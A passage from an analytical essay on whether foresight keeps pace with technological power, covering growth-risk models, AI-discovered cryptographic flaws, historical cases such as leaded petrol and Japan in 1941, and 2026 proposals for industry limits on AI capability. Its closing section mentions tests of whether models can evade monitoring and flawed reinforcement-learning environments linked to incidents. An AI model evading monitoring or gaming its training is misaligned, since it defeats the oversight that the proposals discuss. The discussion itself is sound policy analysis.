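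This simple version gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. With technology at level $A$, people could consume $A$, but the planner lets them consume only a fraction $x$ of it. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^\alpha x^\beta, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \beta > 1.$$

The hazard rises with technology and falls as society gives up more consumption for safety. The condition $\beta > \alpha$ means a society can always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety.

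How much the planner sacrifices depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At $\gamma = 1.5$, for example, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of one more pound to about 35 per cent of what it was. Once the planner starts to buy safety, the best policy satisfies

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v,$$

where $C$ is consumption and $v$ is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the danger that comes with it. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, while $v$ levels off. The hazard rate must therefore fall towards zero, and it falls fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving for ever. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain even under the best policy.

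The hazard therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar hypothesis about pollution. They illustrate it with a simulation that starts in 1949, with growth of 2 per cent a year and $\gamma = 1.5$, a central estimate in economics. They set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, and in the simulation it peaks about 25 years from now. The simulated chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

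The planner in this simulation is far more cautious than any real government. By the paper's formulas, the economy's potential grows at 2 per cent a year, but consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 per cent because the planner spends the rest on safety. Even so, the hazard falls by just 0.4 per cent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by making severe regulation arrive sooner.

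Two further assumptions matter as much as $\gamma$. One is that safety keeps up with technology, either because everything accelerates together or because the planner responds. The paper gives an example in which this fails. Let the hazard be $A_t x_t$, where $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety policies that improve on a schedule independent of technology. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{1/2}$, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{3/2}$, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Ord worries about this situation, in which capability accelerates but wisdom does not.

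The other assumption is that danger comes from having a technology, as with a stockpile of warheads, and not from developing it. If each new invention is a gamble, speed may not matter, since making the same gambles sooner carries the same total risk. Speed may also make things worse, if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn. It is more likely to help under a good planner, but only once she is already paying for safety, and only if one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment cannot, because every laboratory needs its own. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage from that version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can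 be finite, so growth can still be too fast.

Critics doubt that real policy resembles the planner's. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that, with AI, the safety spending may never come if developers fix the values of a very powerful system before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Their model makes a good case against slowing all technology equally, but it is a weaker guide to AI, which may be speeding up far more than the institutions that would have to respond.

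### Weak points in the internet's cryptography

In a recent case, the science behind a technology exposed one of its hazards, and AI sped up the discovery. When someone logs in to a bank, their browser and the bank agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. To learn the key, an eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there.

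The companies told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned, but say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency had already warned operators of sensitive networks on 2 December. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave some confirmation the next day, calling the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

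The hazard-knowledge view predicts much of this. The ability that could have broken the codes reached people who wanted to fix them, and replacements were already available. Cryptographers had spent years preparing these because they feared that quantum computers, none of which is yet powerful enough, would break the old methods. The replacements use different mathematics, so they also help against a danger their designers did not have in mind. Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has this protection. This strongly supports Deutsch and Wildavsky's view that general knowledge helps against surprises.

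The timing was also fortunate. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described earlier attacks, none of which affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed them, saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Knowledge of the hazard has not brought complete protection from it. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the US government's own deadline for the switch is 2030, and some equipment cannot take the new software. Switching next year would not protect messages that a spy has already copied and stored. Anthropic also published a theoretical attack that week on the mathematics behind two of the replacements, though it does not break either. Because two companies found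 the flaws independently within months, a hostile laboratory could probably find them too.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check how serious the flaws are. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a confusing week in which nobody outside would name the affected standards and people online speculated that banking was about to fail. The episode shows that AI can find a hazard quickly and that the people who find it can behave well. Whether the warning came early enough will depend on how fast thousands of organisations replace their software.

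### When the warning comes too late

A believer in the gap argument can accept Deutsch's claim that people always fail because they did not know enough in time, and add that the time is getting shorter. The harm people do before they get a warning is roughly the speed at which they act multiplied by the delay before they find out. Suppose the villages' wells take five years to show damage. If the canal took fifteen years to build, the first stretch would dry up the nearest wells while there was still time to reroute the rest. If the minister's AI finished it in three years, the canal would be running at full flow before the first well failed.

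Deutsch can reply that AI shortens the delay as well. The cryptographic flaws had gone unnoticed for decades until AI models found them, and a minister's AI could run the groundwater model in an afternoon. This is a good answer where a danger can be calculated, but a weaker one where the evidence is slow to appear, as it was with CFCs, which took years to rise into the stratosphere. The outcome also depends partly on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. He thought that if the industry had built its products on bromine, an ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons in the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause.

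Ord points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, which further limits learning by trial. Wildavsky faced a mild form of this objection a few days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view, since mistakes and accidents are part of life. This reply works only for an accident from which the industry could learn. He granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so he and Ord disagree less about extinction than about how many dangers resemble it.

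Theory can sometimes substitute for a trial, but not reliably. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air, and correctly concluded that it could not. But calculations from the same branch of physics were badly wrong about Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected figure of about 6, because its designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Smaller trials are an obvious safeguard and are possible for most technologies, including canals, but they reveal little about a danger that appears only at full scale.

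The last objection is that everyone who studies the history of technology belongs to a civilisation that survived it. If humanity had taken ten gambles, each with a one-in-ten chance of extinction, it would have had about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten, but any later historians would see only ten successes. A record of solved problems is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than it seems.

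Defenders have two replies. First, survivors can still see disasters that fell short of extinction, and if the risk of extinction had been high, one would expect many near-total disasters. There have been fairly few great disasters, which supports the hazard-knowledge view. Second, Deutsch points out that many earlier societies did collapse, and he attributes this to what they did not know. Near misses are evidence against the view, since the officers in the one aboard the submarine B-59 knew what a nuclear torpedo would do.

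## Disasters that decision-makers foresaw and pursued anyway

The gap argument and the hazard-knowledge view both assume that more foresight would help, though they differ on whether foresight keeps pace with power. On the incentives view, more foresight may not help, because people who foresee a disaster may still have reasons to go ahead. If the water minister will lose the next election unless the capital has water by spring, she has no reason to use a more accurate forecast for the wells.

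The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) gives the classic list of five reasons why deliberate action has effects that nobody intended. Only two of them, ignorance and error, are failures of knowledge. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they do not consider later ones, which Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest". Basic values can have the same effect when people treat an action as a duty regardless of its consequences. Merton cites Max Weber's account of the Puritans, who worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, and whose resulting wealth wore away their austerity. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery for workers helped them to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described.

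Merton studied effects that people failed to anticipate, though he saw that ignorance is partly a choice, since finding out takes time and money. In *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman examined governments that could see the harm coming. Stabenow (2017), in *Alternative title*, quotes her three tests for folly: people at the time must have seen the policy as counter-productive, a feasible alternative must have existed, and a group must have pursued the policy beyond any one political lifetime. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books mocked her search for timeless principles as an attempt to become "a sort of Machiavelli for the masses".

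The criticism is fair in one respect, because the remedy depends on why decision-makers went ahead. Competition may push rivals into choices they would otherwise avoid. The harm may fall on other people, or come so far in the future that decision-makers give it little weight. They may have invested too much in a policy to abandon it. Or a good warning may never reach the person who decides, and only in that case would better information solve the problem.

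### Japan in 1941

In April 1941 the Japanese government brought promising young men from across the country to its new Total War Research Institute and had them act as a mock cabinet. They used confidential figures from the ministries they had come from, according to MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama*, which describes a television version of Naoki Inose's book on the exercise. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Maneuvers for Total War No. 1*, a translation that prosecutors used at the Tokyo war crimes trial, lists the moves. The players' country invades a neighbour for its resources in November 1941 and by December is at war with "A" and "B", evidently America and Britain. Early in 1942 air raids burn down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. By July the mock cabinet cannot agree on a further war, because the armed forces are asking for more supplies than the country can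 produce.

The Institute concluded that Japan would win early battles and then lose, as shortages of oil, shipping and factories exhausted it, according to *Momentum to War* (2026), an account of that autumn on the blog Friar Musings. It is less clear how much influence this conclusion had. According to the blog, the leadership received the report throughout September. According to Inose, the army minister, Hideki Tojo, heard the result and answered that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. But Kazuo Horiba, a former staff member, told the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946) that the Institute had no part in real policy. He had an obvious reason to play down its role in that courtroom, though *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political* also describes the Institute as a research body and not an adviser to the government.

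The dispute matters less than it seems because Japan's leaders had the same forecast from other sources. In *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, Wada reports that America made ten times as much steel as Japan and that Japan's oil would last about two years. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said he could not plan the war beyond its third year. When the emperor questioned him in September, he admitted that Japan could not defeat the United States and compared war to an operation with a 30 per cent chance of saving a dying patient. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had predicted a year earlier that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

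The attack came on 7 December. By the Japanese government's count, about 3.1 million Japanese died between 1937 and 1945. Many millions of other people in Asia died too, most of them Chinese.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) attributes the decision to pride and the threat of economic ruin. In July 1941 Japan occupied the south of French Indochina, and the United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80 per cent of Japan's oil. To have the embargo lifted, Japan would have had to withdraw from Indochina and China. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's Privy Council, objected that Japan would lose its gains from two earlier wars and the seizure of Manchuria all at once, a nearly pure case of reasoning from sunk commitments. Rivalry with the United States determined the timing. Japan had 70 per cent of America's naval tonnage in late 1941 and correctly expected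 to have 30 per cent by 1944, so leaders who thought war inevitable preferred to fight early.

Psychologists have a theory of such choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people facing a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it, even at bad odds. Suppose that leaving China costs a Japanese leader 60, that defeat costs 100, and that war has Nagano's 30 per cent chance of costing nothing. War then costs 70 on average, and a leader who simply minimised his losses would withdraw. But on the two psychologists' 1992 estimates, people feel a loss of $x$ roughly in proportion to $x^{0.88}$ and treat a 70 per cent chance of disaster as if it were about 59 per cent. The two options then compare as

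$$60^{0.88} \approx 36.7 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.588 \times 100^{0.88} \approx 33.8,$$

so war feels like the smaller loss. The forecast is the same in both calculations. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, applies this theory to the Japanese army, which could not accept withdrawal from China, and concludes that war was inevitable. That is more than the theory can support, since it describes a tendency, and several of the men involved had doubts.

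Japan's leaders received the forecasts in 1941 but mostly kept their doubts from one another. Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026) reports that most military leaders of cabinet rank revealed doubts about success at some point that October, but not in council. Speaking up was dangerous. In *Reflection by Prime Minister* (2025), Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, recalls that extremists and young officers had murdered three serving prime ministers in the preceding years. According to Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, the historian Eri Hotta also argues in *Japan 1941* (2013) that the structure of decision-making let everyone avoid feeling responsible.

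Japan still does not fit the incentives view perfectly. Its leaders foresaw that they would lose a long war, but they hoped that the Americans would tire of it and that Germany would defeat Britain. *Appendix No 2* records that their own review in late October found the European war would probably drag on. Many of them also believed that Americans were too soft and divided for a long fight, which was a factual error. A better forecast of American resolve might have led them to decide against war.

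The case is also hard to fit to Tuchman's second test, which requires that a feasible alternative was available. Record thinks no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted the American terms, and he quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found a long, agonised debate in the records between two repugnant alternatives. But Japan could have accepted the terms. In 1945 it gave up everything that Hara had wanted to keep, and it later became rich without an empire.

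### Leaded petrol

Folly, in Tuchman's sense, hurts those who commit it, so the term doesn't cover a company that profits by harming others. Leaded petrol is the clearest example. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who later developed CFCs, was working for General Motors when he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engine knock, the uneven burning that wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. Midgley fell ill from it and took a long rest early in 1923. In October 1924 five men died and dozens went to hospital after working with the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

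On 20 May 1925, US Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington on leaded gasoline. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, recounts the conference and takes its title from a company executive's description of the lead additive. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor who had spent years studying lead poisoning in factories, spoke against the additive. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted that spring that the harm would build up too slowly to alarm anyone. He thought that by the time the public and the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline and many cars would run on nothing else.

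Henderson was right on every point. Cumming's committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers over a few months and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might create dangers it had not been able to study, and asked for further research. The government left that research to the industry, which paid the toxicologist Robert Kehoe to do it for the next four decades. Kehoe maintained that the body copes with ordinary amounts of lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no ties to the industry, showed that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural level of lead.

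The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road use, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. The agency estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a combined 824 million IQ points because of lead.

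Companies sold leaded gasoline despite its known dangers mostly because the harm fell on others. Drivers got smoother engines and manufacturers got the profits, while children living near busy roads breathed the lead. Midgley's team knew that grain alcohol also prevents knock, but no company could own it the way it could own a patented additive. Carmakers later designed engines around leaded fuel, which made it harder to give up. The last suppliers knew the additive was dangerous. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials to keep selling it in Iraq and Indonesia, long after rich countries had abandoned it.

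In 1925, however, nobody had proved that small doses harm children, and the committee's study was too short to show it. The companies and the government chose either not to find out or to let an interested party investigate for them, an example of Merton's point that ignorance can follow from interest.

### Exxon's forecasts

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. A year later he wrote that people had five to ten years before the need for hard decisions about energy might become critical. Inside Climate News published these documents in 2015. Exxon also paid for research, and in 1979 it fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air.

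Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, compared every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They found that between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the climate would not change, they averaged 72 per cent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced a discernible human influence in 1995.

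Exxon stressed doubt in public. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier and that waiting another twenty years to act would make little difference. ExxonMobil denies that it knew and concealed the truth. It says that its understanding developed along with everyone else's and that its scientists published much of their work. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules, though he stressed that the case was not about its responsibility for climate change.

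The study avoids one kind of hindsight because the forecasts it scored come from documents that the company's scientists wrote at the time. It does not show what would have happened if Raymond had believed his scientists and acted on their forecasts. An oil company that stops drilling loses its market to others, and most of the damage from its product falls on people who own none of its shares, many of them not yet born. Governments could read similar forecasts in the open literature from 1979 onwards, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since Black's briefing. This case supports the incentives view best of the three, because the forecast was good and reached top management early but changed little.

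### Companies that warn about their own product

In AI development, the people who give the warnings also make the decisions. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a longer warning in an essay in January 2026. All three companies have built much more capable systems since the 2023 statement.

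Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) for releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt and developers can learn from use. He preferred an early start with slow progress to a late start with a sudden leap, which a pause could cause by letting unused computing power build up. Developers also argue that AI could cure diseases and that a pause in democratic countries would give the lead to authoritarian ones.

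Altman's argument for gradual release is a form of the hazard-knowledge view, and it is sensible for failures that are small and visible. The argument from a bet is weaker when several companies make it at once. Each may believe that the risk is 10 per cent if it leads and 20 per cent if a rival does, but at most one of them can be the safest. Each company that joins also gives the others a reason to hurry. A company can still be right that stopping alone would achieve little, and the main question is whether the companies could all stop together.

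By Tuchman's tests, this is not yet folly. The developers see the danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, so they don't believe their own policy is counter-productive. People disagree about whether a feasible alternative exists. Of the causes in the three older cases, rivalry matters most here, and some of the harm falls on people who have no say. Discounting the future explains less than it did for oil, because developers expect the worst dangers within years, and nothing prevents the warning from reaching the person who decides.

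Antitrust law complicates any agreement to slow AI development. It normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, because customers then get less for their money. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

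The suit's claims are unproven, and similar public statements do not necessarily amount to an agreement. But the suit gives companies that want a joint slowdown, including those whose leaders have proposed limits on capability, another reason to hesitate, and it gives companies that would rather not slow down a respectable excuse.

### Hindsight and the warnings that worked

The main objection to the incentives view is that its supporters choose cases that ended in disaster. Suppose a hundred projects each come with a serious warning, the people in charge ignore all of them, and ten of the warnings come true. A historian who studies the ten disasters finds a neglected warning behind every one and concludes that leaders never listen. But ignoring the warning did no harm in the other ninety cases, and few people write books about those. Tuchman's first test, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's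 *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (2022), guards against judging past leaders by present ideas. It does not guard against this error, because a warning made at the time can still be one of many, most of which did not come true.

False alarms are easy to find. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, largely because farmers grew more food. Tojo's precedent was also real, since Japan had attacked a much larger Russia in 1904 and won.

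People also heed warnings. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US government, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a handful in the United States. Governments acted on the danger to the ozone layer by adopting the Montreal Protocol.

Someone who thinks incentives determine whether leaders heed warnings can answer that Kelsey earned nothing from sales and that chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell. That is plausible, but the same reasoning can be applied after the fact whether leaders listened or not, which risks making the view impossible to refute. A fair test needs a case in which the incentive changed while knowledge stayed much the same.

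In the early 1970s, carmakers decided to fit catalytic converters to meet new American limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had helped create the market for leaded petrol, now wanted it gone. The government required filling stations to offer unleaded fuel in order to protect the converters. Evidence that lead harmed health was growing in the same years, so the converters may not fully explain the industry's change of position. Still, after resisting doctors for half a century, the industry changed its position within a few years of acquiring a reason of its own.

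### What a better forecast would change

Simple arithmetic shows when foresight matters. Suppose that a decision-maker gains $B$ from a project that will cause harm $D$ in $t$ years with probability $p$. She bears only a share $s$ of the harm and discounts the future at a rate $r$ a year. She goes ahead if

$$B > \frac{s\,p\,D}{(1+r)^t}.$$

A better forecast changes only a decision-maker's estimates of $p$ and $D$. Suppose $B$ is 25 and the harm is 100, due in fifty years. A planner who counts all the harm ($s = 1$) and discounts at 2 per cent weighs it at 18.6 if she thinks it has an even chance of happening, so she goes ahead. If an AI system convinces her that the harm is certain, she weighs it at 37.2 and stops. A company that bears a twentieth of the harm and discounts at 7 per cent weighs it at 0.085 before the forecast and 0.17 after it. The company goes ahead in both cases, because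 both figures are far below 25.

AI amplification can push this calculation further toward going ahead. If the canal takes fifteen years to build, the minister is blamed for the cost and a successor opens it. If AI lets her open it before the election, the benefit comes during her term and the wells fail after it.

In a race, more information can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. In the model, the risk rises as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it must give up to win. This result concerns what teams know about capabilities, not about the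 hazard, and it depends on the assumption that the first team takes everything.

On the incentives view, a forecast can still be useful, depending on who receives it. Patterson's measurements did not persuade the makers of leaded petrol, but they helped regulators who were willing to act. An accurate forecast would not stop the callous minister, but it could change the outcome if it reached the forty villages or a court that can halt the canal.

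## The argument that AI can be built to improve judgment first

People can influence how fast capability and judgment grow. The water minister's AI is good at comparing routes and drafting tenders because developers trained it on those tasks, and it does not mention the wells because nobody designed it to. According to the fourth position, the gap comes largely from such choices about what to build and when, so developers and governments could narrow it by choosing differently.

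Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, argues that wisdom is in a race with the power of technology. People used to gain wisdom by making mistakes with a technology, so they invented cars first and seat belts later. Like Ord, he thinks this no longer works when the first serious mistake might be the last. He blames much of the delay in gaining wisdom on incentives. He borrows a point from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, that problems such as overfishing are bad Nash equilibria, in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. Tegmark therefore counts laws and economic systems that reward cooperation as part of wisdom, which brings him close to the incentives view.

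In 2016 Tegmark called for wisdom to grow faster but did not ask for technology to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he leads, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the leading companies agreed.

### Building the tools first

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in detail for speeding up the development of AI tools that improve judgment. They accept that markets will produce most of the valuable AI applications soon after these become possible, so nobody can bring a tool forward by decades. But while AI is improving quickly, a few months could decide whether a dangerous ability arrives before or after the ability that guards against it.

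Suppose that in January ministries get AI that can plan canals, and in September they get AI that can forecast how a canal will affect wells. If ministries worldwide start five canals a month, forty go ahead without a forecast. If someone gets the forecasting tool to them by March instead, only ten do.

A forecasting tool would estimate the risk to the minister's villages. If the villagers trusted its record too, both sides could at least argue from the same prediction. Another tool would check the contractors' claims about the river. To train a tool that finds flaws in plans, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of known errors. For canals, these would come from the reports of old inquiries. A negotiating tool could search thousands of ways to share the water, and could use facts that neither side wants to show the other, such as the least the villages would accept. The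 last group of tools would help people reflect on moral questions and notice a serious moral error before they commit it.

Developers can speed up a tool's development by collecting data for the task and writing tests that score performance on it, because a clear score helps a system learn quickly and gives developers a target. They can also build software around an existing model to make it better at one job, and companies and governments can set aside computing power for the work. Some obstacles, such as a clumsy interface or an institution that is not ready to adopt the tool, have little to do with AI. A small group can work on most of these problems alone, whereas slowing a technology usually takes wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such tools.

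By December 2026, the specialised tools were still mostly plans and pilots. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) covers five areas: collective epistemics (how a society works out what is true), decision support, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness proposes "ambient superforecasting", which would let anyone type a question about the future and get an estimate as good as a superforecaster's. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal decisions proposes a recommendation system that serves what users would endorse on reflection, whereas most current systems aim at short-term engagement. The sketches describe what near-term AI could do, and Forethought admits that even a world that saw its challenges clearly might fail to meet them. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship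 on AI for Human Reasoning* offered builders 12 weeks of support and stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to start pilot projects, which is very little compared with what companies spend on general-purpose models.

A few related systems have had real users. Community Notes, on the social network X, shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs draft notes, though people continued to rate them. Google DeepMind has tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It read the written opinions of a small group, drafted a statement the members might share, and revised it after their criticism. In results published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But the participants were discussing public questions with strangers, and had much less to lose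 than villagers bargaining over a river. Most people who want help with a decision ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which will look for flaws in a plan if the user asks it to.

### Limiting power until safeguards catch up

The other remedy, slowing AI development, has gained unexpected supporters. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to promise not to cross shared limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

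Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing a limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They want the rules to be shared because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, as they say OpenAI did when it paused some of its own training in September.

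*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". They would loosen limits on AI as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. If those capabilities include better judgment, tools that improve it would help justify more powerful AI, and the limits and the tools would work together.

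One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

The proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that moves can still restrain people, as a speed limit does even if the authorities raise it after improving the road. But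 it would do little if each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve for pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated. He wants to prevent AI from building better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight, but he sees three problems with basing a limit on loss.

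The first is that loss reflects only the early stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model's abilities can improve greatly while its loss stays the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, cites Kaplan's figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A cap between those two loss values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

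Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as strong. A cap on the first stage would also push them to do more in the second, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

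Kaplan would therefore add three measures: a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. He links this to Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic had already made a start in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

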